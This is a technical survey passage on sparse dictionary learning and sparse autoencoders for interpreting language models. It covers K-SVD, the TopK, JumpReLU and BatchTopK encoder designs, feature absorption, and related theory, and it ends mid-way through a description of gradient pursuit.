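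The vector for "tie" isn't enough to identify the word's meanings, because it can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. Sharing a dictionary across words narrows the possibilities, since the clothing sense of "tie" should use the same atom as "shoe" and "jacket". Arora and colleagues ran K-SVD on 300-dimensional vectors, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. The atoms for "tie" corresponded to clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singing. The opera atom is a mistake, and such mistakes were common in the last atom or two. Allowing more than five atoms mostly added small coefficients that were indistinguishable from noise.

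They chose the number of atoms by running K-SVD several times from different random starts. Many atoms from one run closely matched atoms from another, and merging the duplicates from two runs left about as many atoms as a single run had. This suggests the data determined many of the atoms. But about 100 of the 2,000 had no discernible meaning.

A word vector is the same in every sentence, but in a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, a word's vector depends on the surrounding text and changes from layer to layer. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, a language model from 2018 with 768-dimensional activation vectors. A shared dictionary makes sense because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a direction that one layer adds can persist in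 later ones. Yun, Chen and colleagues limited the atoms to length one and computed non-negative codes with FISTA, which converged within 1,000 steps.

One of their atoms came to represent "left" as a verb. At the input, its coefficient was no higher for the verb than for other uses of "left". By layer 4, this coefficient alone identified the verb with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as a copy of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another atom responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest activations in layer 6 fitted this description, but 95.5% did in layer 10. We can't infer from these selected examples how interpretable the average atom was.

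### The turn to autoencoders

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition gave researchers a reason to expect overcomplete dictionaries inside language models. They drew on compressed sensing to argue that if the features are sparse, an activation vector can play the role of the short list of measurements, and researchers should be able to recover the features from it. Engineers who use compressed sensing know the matrix $D$, but in a neural network training produces $D$, so interpretability researchers have to learn it as well.

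Another option was to build networks without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), even training networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons still responded to unrelated things. In a simplified example, one neuron can only be on or off, and four equally common features each call for a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, even though superposition is impossible here. The remaining option was to apply dictionary learning to ordinary networks after training.

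Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested whether a simple autoencoder could recover a known dictionary from artificial data. The dictionary had twice as many random directions as the data had dimensions, and each input combined a few of them. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to appear together. To score the result, they took each true direction's highest cosine similarity to any learned direction and averaged these values.

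The autoencoder recovered nearly all the true atoms over almost a tenfold range of L1 penalties, and with dictionaries from one to eight times the size of the true one. When the penalty was too low, the reconstruction was good but the atoms were wrong, so we can't use reconstruction error to check whether the dictionary is right. Conjecture's *Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) replicated these results. The test was favourable because random directions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, which suits a one-step encoder.

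The results were inconclusive on a small language model, where the true features are unknown. Sharkey and colleagues had to use indirect signs of success, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same atoms. These signs had indicated the right settings on artificial data, but they looked different on the language model, and the dictionaries often did not match. Sharkey later said that those autoencoders were probably undertrained. He also regretted giving a tentative estimate of over 100,000 features for a model with 256-dimensional vectors, because many readers had taken it too seriously.

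### The equations and their classical counterparts

Two groups published more convincing results on language models within weeks of each other in 2023. The version that Bricken and colleagues used became the standard starting point. Its encoder and decoder are

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = Dh + b_d ,$$

and training minimises the average over all inputs of

$$\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1 , \qquad \text{with } \|d_j\|_2 = 1 \text{ for every } j .$$

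Apart from the biases and a factor of ½, this is the classical dictionary learning objective, but with $h$ restricted to what the encoder can compute. Most parts of the method have a classical counterpart:

| Part of the SAE | Classical counterpart |
|---|---|
| Decoder matrix $D$ | The dictionary |
| Columns of length one | The limit on the length of atoms |
| Encoder | The solver that finds a code for each input |
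| Encoder bias $b_e$ | The threshold $-\lambda$ in a step of ISTA, but learned separately for each atom |
| Shared bias $b_d$ | Subtracting the mean from the data beforehand |
| Resetting atoms that have stopped being active | K-SVD's replacement of rarely used atoms |

The length rule has the same purpose as in the classical objective. The shared bias $b_d$ gives the atoms a common starting point. If activation vectors are centred far from zero, an SAE without this bias has to use some of its atoms on every input to represent the centre.

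The decoder's gradient step has the same form as Olshausen and Field's 1996 update, because the derivative of the squared error with respect to atom $d_j$ is $-2h_j(x - \hat x)$. Bricken and colleagues also repaired unused atoms, as K-SVD does. Four times during training, they looked for atoms that had been inactive for 12,500 steps and replaced each with an input chosen at random, favouring inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly.

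SAEs differ from sparse coding mainly in their encoder, which doesn't search for the best code for each input. An SAE's loss can therefore never be lower than that of an exact solver with the same dictionary, and is usually higher. The difference is called the *amortisation gap*.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a simpler encoder, with $W = D^\top$ and no shared bias. This is exactly one step of ISTA from zero, with a learned threshold for each atom. Tying the two matrices halves the memory needed. It didn't hurt performance on the *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, but it sometimes did on the activations of the MLP layers, which contain the transformer's neurons.

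Bricken and colleagues let $W$ differ from $D^\top$, and found that the encoder used this freedom to tell similar atoms apart. Take two atoms of length one with an inner product of 0.9. An encoder vector $w$ that responds to $d_1$ but not to $d_2$ needs $w^\top d_1 = 1$ and $w^\top d_2 = 0$, and the shortest such vector is

$$w = \frac{d_1 - 0.9\,d_2}{0.19} .$$

Its cosine similarity with $d_1$ is only 0.44. It is also 2.3 times as long as $d_1$, which makes it more sensitive to noise. Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between encoder and decoder vectors in a replication that Bricken and colleagues published alongside their own results. He concluded that the encoder detects a feature while avoiding interference from similar features, whereas the decoder represents the feature's direction.

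### The first dictionaries and the evidence for their features

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions. Their dictionaries had between half and eight times as many atoms as dimensions, and they trained each on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which took under an hour on one graphics card. Bricken and colleagues used a smaller model but far more data. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, 168 of which were never active on 100 million test tokens.

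To measure interpretability, Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe an atom from examples of text that activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the atom's activity on other text, and the atom's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, SAE atoms scored far higher than single dimensions, random directions, and directions from PCA or independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions where the data are least like a bell curve. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA directions, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Many descriptions predicted activity poorly even in an early layer, where the first five atoms' scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

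In Bricken and colleagues' paper, one author rated atoms and neurons without knowing which were which. On a scale up to 14, the median rating was 12 for the atoms and 0 for the neurons. The team also examined a few atoms in detail. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one atom was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The dictionary for a second transformer, trained from a different random start, contained an atom whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic-script atom.

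An interpretable atom may reflect something the network has learned or only a pattern in the text. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new SAE on its activations. Many of the resulting atoms responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) used automated scoring and found that atoms from random and trained transformers were similarly interpretable across model sizes and layers. High interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found features the network learned.

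Experiments that change the activations are better evidence, because an SAE isn't trained on what the network does next. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic atom's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. Cunningham and colleagues found an atom for apostrophes whose removal mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token. They also edited activations to change which name Pythia-410M would use to complete a sentence, and needed to edit fewer SAE atoms than PCA directions for the same effect. These results show that some atoms affect the output in the expected way, but they don't show that the network uses each atom as a separate unit.

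The dictionaries also left a lot out. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Roughly, its predictions became as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, and their largest preserved 94.5%.

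Neither group found a natural number of atoms or level of sparsity. As Cunningham and colleagues varied the L1 penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition. In one of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries, over a hundred atoms responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. One atom for "the in physics" makes a sparser code than separate atoms for "the" and "physics", so the L1 penalty may have created such atoms even if the network represents the two separately. But Bricken and colleagues suspected that the network uses some combined features, because such features allow sharper predictions of the next word.

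### The case for a weak encoder

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before choosing the SAE, which they describe as a "weak dictionary learning algorithm". One reason for the choice was scale, since they had 8 billion inputs. A thousand steps of FISTA, the number that Yun and colleagues allowed, take about 2,000 times as much computation per input as one pass through an encoder.

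The other reason was a concern that iterative methods might be too strong and recover features that the network itself can't access. The three atoms 120 degrees apart in the plane illustrate this. For the input $x = d_1 + 0.4\,d_2$, non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit correctly gives $d_2$ a coefficient of 0.4. But the inner product of $x$ with $d_2$ is $-0.1$, so a neuron in the next layer that computes this inner product and applies a ReLU outputs zero. If the rest of the network detects features only in this way, it can't detect $d_2$ in $x$. A one-layer encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should have similar limits.

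Bricken and colleagues support this argument by pointing out that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard and that a neural network certainly isn't solving it. But matching pursuit and ISTA don't solve that problem either, and a few steps of ISTA amount to a small neural network.

A transformer with many layers might do something similar. One layer could detect the strongest features, and later layers could correct for the interference they cause, much as the second step of ISTA does. A later layer might then be able to detect a feature that the next layer can't. We don't know how much of this transformers do, since their layers also perform other computations. This reply also doesn't apply to the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied.

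A more basic objection is that the encoder is the analyst's instrument and not part of the network. Its purpose is to work out how much of each atom went into an activation vector, and there is no reason for it to share the network's limits. A network can also use a feature without detecting it. In a one-layer transformer, the path from the MLP activations to the output is approximately a linear map $A$, so

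$$Ax = A d_1 + 0.4\,A d_2 .$$

The atom $d_2$ affects the output in proportion to its coefficient even though no neuron computes that coefficient, so an encoder that outputs zero for $d_2$ hides this effect.

The concern is still partly valid, because a stronger solver can lower the error with atoms that had nothing to do with producing the input. But a weak encoder doesn't prevent this, because it is trained to reconstruct activations, not to imitate how later layers use them. An SAE can therefore also report features that the network doesn't use. Removing an atom's contribution and measuring the effect on the output tests this more directly, and works with codes from any encoder.

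The laboratories that did much to popularise SAEs have moved away from the goal of fully decomposing networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic towards safety work expected to be useful within 18 months, including monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text.

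## How sparse autoencoders enforce sparsity, 2023 to 2026

Researchers want SAE codes with a low L0, the number of non-zero coefficients, but gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly. Lowering a coefficient from 0.40 to 0.39 doesn't change L0, so the derivative is zero, and L0 jumps when the coefficient reaches zero. In 2023, researchers penalised L1 instead, as in basis pursuit. Most later designs are attempts to get closer to L0 while still using gradient descent.

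The designs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ that turns *pre-activations*, the numbers that come out of the encoder's matrix multiplication, into a code. Suppose an SAE has five atoms and an input gives the pre-activations

$$v = (2.0,\ 0.9,\ 0.4,\ 0.2,\ -0.3).$$

Suppose also that this input contains only the first two atoms, with coefficients 2.0 and 0.9, and that the other three numbers are interference.

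| Design | Setting | Code |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no threshold | $(2.0,\ 0.9,\ 0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0)$ |
| ReLU | bias lowered by 0.5 | $(1.5,\ 0.4,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ |
| Gated | gate opens above 0.5 | $(2.0,\ 0.9,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ |
| JumpReLU | threshold 0.5 | $(2.0,\ 0.9,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ |
| TopK | $k = 2$ | $(2.0,\ 0.9,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ |

### From L1 to thresholds

In the 2023 design, ReLU alone removes only negative interference. To remove the positive interference values, 0.4 and 0.2, training has to lower the biases, which also lowers the true coefficients. The result is soft thresholding, with the same shrinkage as the lasso.

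One could scale the coefficients back up after training. But Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this isn't enough, because the penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. Their *Gated SAE* separates the choice of atoms from the estimate of their coefficients:

$$h = \mathbb{1}[g > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(m), \qquad g = W_g(x - b_d) + b_g, \qquad m = W_m(x - b_d) + b_m .$$

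Here $\mathbb{1}[g>0]$ is 1 where the gate $g$ is positive and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the example, the gate is $g = v - 0.5$, which is positive only in the first two entries. Those entries take their full coefficients from $m = v$.

The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of $g$, so it no longer pulls down the coefficients in $m$. But the on-off step passes no gradient back to the gate, which therefore needs a training signal of its own. The loss includes a second reconstruction of $x$, made from $\mathrm{ReLU}(g)$ with a frozen copy of the decoder:

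$$\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathrm{ReLU}(g)\|_1 + \|x - \hat x_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(g))\|_2^2 .$$

Statisticians do something similar when they use the lasso to choose variables and then refit the coefficients by least squares. The extra reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%. To compensate, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs in their comparison 50% more atoms. On language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs still typically needed half as many active atoms as the ordinary SAEs for a similar reconstruction.

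To save parameters, each row of $W_m$ is a positive multiple of the same row of $W_g$. The gate and the coefficient then depend on the same inner product, and the encoder simplifies to a single layer with the function

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(v) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the non-negative form of *hard thresholding*, which solves the L0 problem exactly when the atoms are perpendicular. Keeping an atom with inner product $v$ adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, and dropping it adds $v^2$ to the squared error, so it is best to keep the atom whenever $v > \sqrt\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.5.

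Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained SAEs of this kind with an L0 penalty and a separate threshold for each atom. For a single input, a tiny change in $\theta$ usually makes no difference to the loss. The *average* loss does change smoothly, because among many inputs there are always some whose pre-activation lies close to the threshold. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I \mid v = \theta] - \lambda\big)\, p(\theta),$$

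where $I$ is the increase in squared error from dropping the atom on such a borderline input, and $p(\theta)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. If dropping the atom costs less than $\lambda$ on average, training raises the threshold. Otherwise it lowers it.

To estimate this derivative, training uses the inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around $\theta$. If the window is too narrow, it contains few inputs and the estimate is noisy. If it is too wide, the estimate is biased. The penalty adjusts only the thresholds, and the rest of the SAE learns from reconstruction error alone.

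The JumpReLU paper compared SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU reconstructed better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK. Five people rated 405 randomly chosen atoms and found the three designs about equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK had more atoms that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These atoms tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

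### Fixing the number of active atoms

TopK keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations, so it needs no sparsity penalty and minimises reconstruction error alone. This corresponds to the classical problem of approximating a signal with at most $k$ atoms. TopK selects all its atoms at once, whereas orthogonal matching pursuit selects them one at a time, subtracting the contribution of those already chosen before it selects the next. Makhzani and Frey used TopK in 2013, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* later applied it to GPT-4 activations, with 16 million atoms and 40 billion training tokens.

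TopK avoids shrinkage and lets researchers set L0 exactly, without trying different values of $\lambda$. The OpenAI team found that TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and that the advantage grew with dictionary size. However, large dictionaries tend to have many "dead" atoms, which are never active. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of atoms were dead. The team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead atoms to reconstruct what the active ones miss. This reduced the share of dead atoms to 7% in the largest SAE. But when that SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computation.

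The fixed budget is also a drawback, because inputs differ in how many atoms they need. In the example, $k = 3$ would keep the interference of 0.4, and $k = 1$ would drop the true coefficient of 0.9. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore share the budget across a batch of $n$ inputs, keeping the $nk$ largest pre-activations in the whole batch and setting the others to zero.

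Add a second input with pre-activations $(1.5, 1.1, 1.0, 0.2, -0.4)$, and let $k = 2$, so that the two inputs share four places:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | $(2.0,\ 0.9,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $(1.5,\ 1.1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ |
| BatchTopK | $(2.0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $(1.5,\ 1.1,\ 1.0,\ 0,\ 0)$ |

BatchTopK drops the 0.9 in the first input to keep the 1.0 in the second. If the atoms are perpendicular, this lowers the total squared error by $1.0^2 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. But the first input loses one of its atoms only because of the other input in its batch. To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues average the smallest value kept in each batch over a number of batches and use the result as a single JumpReLU threshold for all atoms.

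Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, where it reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average L0. It used one active atom for some inputs and more than 80 for others. The inputs with very few active atoms included the marker at the start of each text, which carries little information. On Gemma, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity setting tested, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest, $k = 16$. They did not test whether the atoms were interpretable.

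They also argue that JumpReLU requires extensive tuning to reach a particular L0. This is true with the ordinary penalty, but the JumpReLU paper also describes an alternative penalty on the squared distance from a chosen L0. BatchTopK has remained in use. For example, every SAE trained in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it.

### Which concepts an encoder can separate

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that these designs also differ in which concepts they can find. They describe an encoder as a *projection*: it computes the pre-activations $v$ and then moves to the nearest point in a permitted set $\mathcal S$,

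$$\sigma(v) = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal S} \|h - v\|_2^2 .$$

For ReLU, $\mathcal S$ contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors may also have at most $k$ non-zero entries. JumpReLU is a sum of two projections, one onto the non-negative vectors and one onto the vectors of zeros and ones. In the example,

$$(1.5,\ 0.4,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0) + 0.5 \times (1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0) = (2.0,\ 0.9,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0).$$

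The first part is soft thresholding, and the second gives back the 0.5 that soft thresholding took away.

These projections find the permitted code nearest to $v$, which may not be the code that best reconstructs $x$. The two codes are the same if the atoms are perpendicular and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, but they can differ in an overcomplete dictionary.

The permitted set also determines where in activation space an atom can be active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. An atom can therefore respond to one concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. With TopK, whether an atom is active depends on the other atoms too. Without biases, doubling the input doubles every pre-activation and leaves their order unchanged, so TopK can separate concepts only by direction. It also uses the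 same number of atoms for every concept, however many dimensions the concept varies in.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on data where each concept was a cluster of points. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters far from the origin and others close to it, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored each atom by F1, treating it as a detector for one cluster. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK atoms scored about equally on inner and outer clusters, and not very well on average.

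In a second test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more atoms for the higher-dimensional clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them across a range of settings.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder, SpaDE, to handle both difficulties. It measures the squared distance from the input to each atom's learned prototype, negates the distances and multiplies them by a constant, then projects the result onto the non-negative vectors whose entries add up to 1. This lets an atom be active in a bounded region around its prototype and lets the number of active atoms vary. The best SpaDE atoms had an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. SpaDE's best atoms also scored highest in two other tests. One used a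 small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. The other used DINOv2, a vision model, with ten classes of photographs as the concepts. For four of those classes, including tench and French horn, the best atom reached an F1 of 1.

These experiments show that an encoder can miss a concept that is clearly present, but they don't measure how often this happens in language models. Hindupur and colleagues used mutually exclusive concepts, so each input belonged to one cluster. Under superposition, an input is a sum of several features, and a method that recognises clusters may not be able to separate them. SpaDE's coefficients add up to 1, so its reconstructions are weighted averages of its atoms (plus a constant). More generally, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes between treating concepts as directions, which lets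 reconstructions extend outwards without limit, and treating them as points, which keeps reconstructions within the shape that the points enclose.

### The penalty as a prior

The sparsity penalty carries assumptions of its own. Suppose that $x$ equals $Dh$ plus Gaussian noise, and that before seeing $x$ we consider a non-negative code $h$ more probable the smaller its L1:

$$p(h) \propto e^{-c\|h\|_1} = e^{-c h_1}\, e^{-c h_2} \cdots e^{-c h_m} .$$

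For a suitable $c$, the most probable code given $x$ is then the one that minimises squared error plus the L1 penalty. Because this prior is a product with one factor per coefficient, it treats the coefficients as independent. Under this prior, knowing that "dog" is active doesn't change the probability that "poodle" is. An L0 penalty is also a sum with one term per coefficient, so it treats them as independent too. TopK doesn't, because including one atom in the code leaves fewer places for the others, but it also has no preference for atoms that usually occur together.

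The loss is also a sum over inputs, so the prior treats the codes of neighbouring tokens as independent. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* examines the effect of this independence in vision models, which divide an image into a grid of patches and compute an activation vector for each. Shuffling an image's patches and their codes in the same way leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not favour an atom that covers a whole staircase over several atoms that each cover scattered pieces of it. In DINOv2, however, neighbouring patches predict each other's activations better than random patches from the same image do.

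Spatial-SAE splits each code into a smooth part and a local part. One encoder predicts a patch's smooth part from the surrounding patches alone, and a second encodes what remains. The loss penalises differences between the smooth codes of neighbouring patches.

The first test used artificial data with known atoms, in 300 pairs of runs for each of four designs. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures, from 0 to 1, how well the learned atoms or codes match the true ones after the best pairing. Spatial-SAE had the higher MCC in every pair with TopK and BatchTopK, in 98.7% of pairs with JumpReLU and in 85.7% with ReLU. It also reconstructed the data better with JumpReLU but always worse with the other three.

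On DINOv2 activations, the best atom for each type of object became better at detecting that type. With TopK, its average F1 rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a trained linear classifier's. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine detail that changes from one patch to the next.

Some of the improvement could come from giving the encoder access to neighbouring patches, so the researchers also trained the same two-part model without the spatial penalty. Adding the penalty raised F1 on the artificial data in every setting, by up to 6.9 percentage points. The artificial data had smooth regions built in, which favours the method, although the researchers chose not to generate them from the prior that Spatial-SAE uses.

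### When the lowest loss gives the wrong atoms

Spatial-SAE often found better atoms even though its reconstructions were worse. The objective itself can favour the wrong atoms when one feature occurs only with another, as "poodle" does with "dog".

Suppose a network has a general direction $g = (1, 0)$ for words that start with "s" and a specific direction $s = (0, 1)$ for the word "short". On most words that start with "s", the activation is $g$. On "short", it is $g + s = (1, 1)$. Compare the true dictionary with one that replaces $s$ by the sum, scaled to length one, $a = (0.707, 0.707)$:

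| | Code for other "s" words | Code for "short" | L0 for "short" | L1 for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms $g$ and $s$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 1)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Atoms $g$ and $a$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 1.41)$ | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the wrong one has sparser codes. Its first atom seems to represent "starts with s", yet it is inactive on "short". This is *feature absorption*, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024 using this pair of features.

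Absorption can occur without any failure of the encoder, because a single layer can compute the absorbed codes exactly, with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.41\,x_2)$. One-pass encoders may still make absorption worse.

Absorption can lower the total loss even if the specific feature sometimes occurs alone. On the input $s$, the best non-negative code with $g$ and $a$ has a squared error of 0.5. With an L0 penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the wrong dictionary has the lower total loss if $s$ occurs without $g$ less than one-sixth of the time.

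An L1 penalty leads gradient descent towards absorption step by step, while an L0 penalty rewards only complete absorption. If training tilts the second atom slightly towards $g$, to a direction proportional to $(\varepsilon, 1)$, the L1 of "short" falls from 2 to about $2 - \varepsilon$. Its L0 remains 2 until the atom reaches $a$.

Two theoretical papers study such solutions under very different assumptions. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that activations are exact non-negative sums of $n$ true features. They analyse a reconstruction loss with no sparsity penalty, and assume that features are active so rarely that they can approximate this loss by considering each feature on its own. They prove that the approximate loss is zero if and only if the SAE correctly reconstructs each feature on its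 own, and that an SAE with more atoms than features can achieve this without recovering any of them.

For example, let the true features be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let the SAE have three unit-length atoms in the directions $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. If the encoder is the transpose of the decoder followed by ReLU, the SAE reconstructs each feature perfectly from two atoms, each with a coefficient of 0.707, but no atom has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature. Any L0 or L1 penalty would be lower for the true atoms, since they need only one coefficient of 1. This kind of failure therefore comes from leaving out the penalty, whereas the failure in the "short" example comes from the penalty, which is lower for the wrong atoms.

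Tang and colleagues also prove that the loss has many *partial minima*, where no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone would lower it. In some of them, one atom responds to several features while others are never active. They also explain absorption as a partial minimum where training can get stuck. Gradient descent changes the encoder and decoder together, so it may leave such a point. But in a test on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting inactive atoms during training lowered the final loss, as one would expect if training had been stuck.

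The rarity assumption is very strong. The proof requires each feature to be active on at most one input in $n$, so inputs have at most one active feature on average. Even at that limit, the theorem allows an approximation error as large as the largest possible squared error, so it is informative only for even rarer features. The paper's own benchmark doesn't meet the condition, because each of its 1,000 features is active on about 1% of inputs, so about ten are active on an average input.

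On that benchmark, Tang and colleagues found that TopK recovered 84.9% of the features at a cosine similarity above 0.95, and BatchTopK 84.8%. ReLU and JumpReLU recovered none. These results probably exaggerate the difference between the designs. The scores compare the true features with the encoder's vectors instead of the atoms, and a good encoder vector may point away from its feature to avoid interference. The average best match for ReLU was also only 0.205, barely above the roughly 0.15 expected from random vectors, which suggests that training had failed. Fixing some atoms in advance to known features raised recovery of the rest to 87.6% for TopK and 89.4% for BatchTopK.

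Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, makes no assumption about how the data arose. The paper studies the classical L1 objective with non-negative codes and no encoder, so each input gets its best code. Dorrell derives a condition that every local minimum must satisfy. For two atoms, take all the inputs where $d_1$ is inactive, and compute

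$$\frac{h_2 - \bar h_2}{\bar h_2}$$

for each, where $\bar h_2$ is the average of $h_2$ over the whole data set. The number $-d_1^\top d_2$ must lie between the smallest and the largest of these values.

Suppose $h_2$ is 1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest. If the two atoms are active independently, $h_2$ takes both values while $d_1$ is inactive, so the range runs from $-1$ to $9$ and atoms at any angle satisfy the condition. But if $d_2$ is active only when $d_1$ is, then $h_2$ is always 0 while $d_1$ is inactive, and the range is the single point $-1$. The condition then requires $d_1^\top d_2 = 1$, so the two atoms must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain one atom for a general feature and a different atom that is active only when the first one is. Absorption removes this conflict because it makes the two atoms active on different inputs.

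This result and Tang and colleagues' account of absorption describe different problems, although they seem to conflict over whether absorption is a training error or an optimal solution. Considering each feature on its own leaves out the inputs where a general and a specific feature occur together, which are exactly the inputs where absorption saves a coefficient. For features that always overlap, Dorrell's analysis is more relevant, at least for SAEs with an L1 penalty.

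Dorrell also tested the condition on a ReLU SAE for GPT-2 Small. None of the about 14 million ordered pairs of its 3,700 sufficiently active atoms violated it on the kind of web text used in training. Violations appeared on French and German text, computer code, and activations from other layers. In one violation on French text, an atom for French loan words was active wherever an atom for a grammatical word was. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a dictionary is optimal, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. A firmer conclusion is that the absence of such pairs in an SAE doesn't show that the network itself has no general and specific features.

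Adding atoms doesn't solve the problem. If an input uses two atoms with different directions, one new atom pointing straight at the input gives the same reconstruction with a lower L1, just as $a$ does for "short". With enough atoms, the best dictionary has one for every direction from the decoder's bias to an input, and in the extreme case one for every input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* makes the same point about TopK, since an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with $k = 1$ and reveal nothing about the data's structure. Dorrell concludes that atoms will keep splitting into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. A better encoder would not prevent this, because the analysis already uses the best code for every input.

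## Testing the encoder with the dictionary held fixed, 2024 to 2026

An SAE can produce bad codes because its dictionary is bad or because its encoder makes poor use of a good one. Smith's inference-time optimisation, from Google DeepMind's 2024 progress update, separates these causes. It keeps a trained SAE's dictionary and replaces only the encoder, so any change in the results must come from the codes.

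### Gradient pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit would have been the obvious algorithm to use. But it solves a least-squares problem exactly after choosing each atom, and the usual matrix methods for this run poorly on the chips that run language models. Smith used *gradient pursuit*, an existing algorithm that takes a single step of gradient descent instead. For non-negative codes, each round works like this:

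1. Compute the residual $r = x - Dh$ and its inner product with every atom.
2. Add the atom with the largest inner product to the set of selected atoms.
3. Let $g$ contain the inner products from step 1 for the selected atoms, and zeros for all the others. Moving the selected coefficients in this direction reduces the squared error fastest.
4. Move along $g$ by the amount that reduces the error most, and set any negative coefficients to zero:

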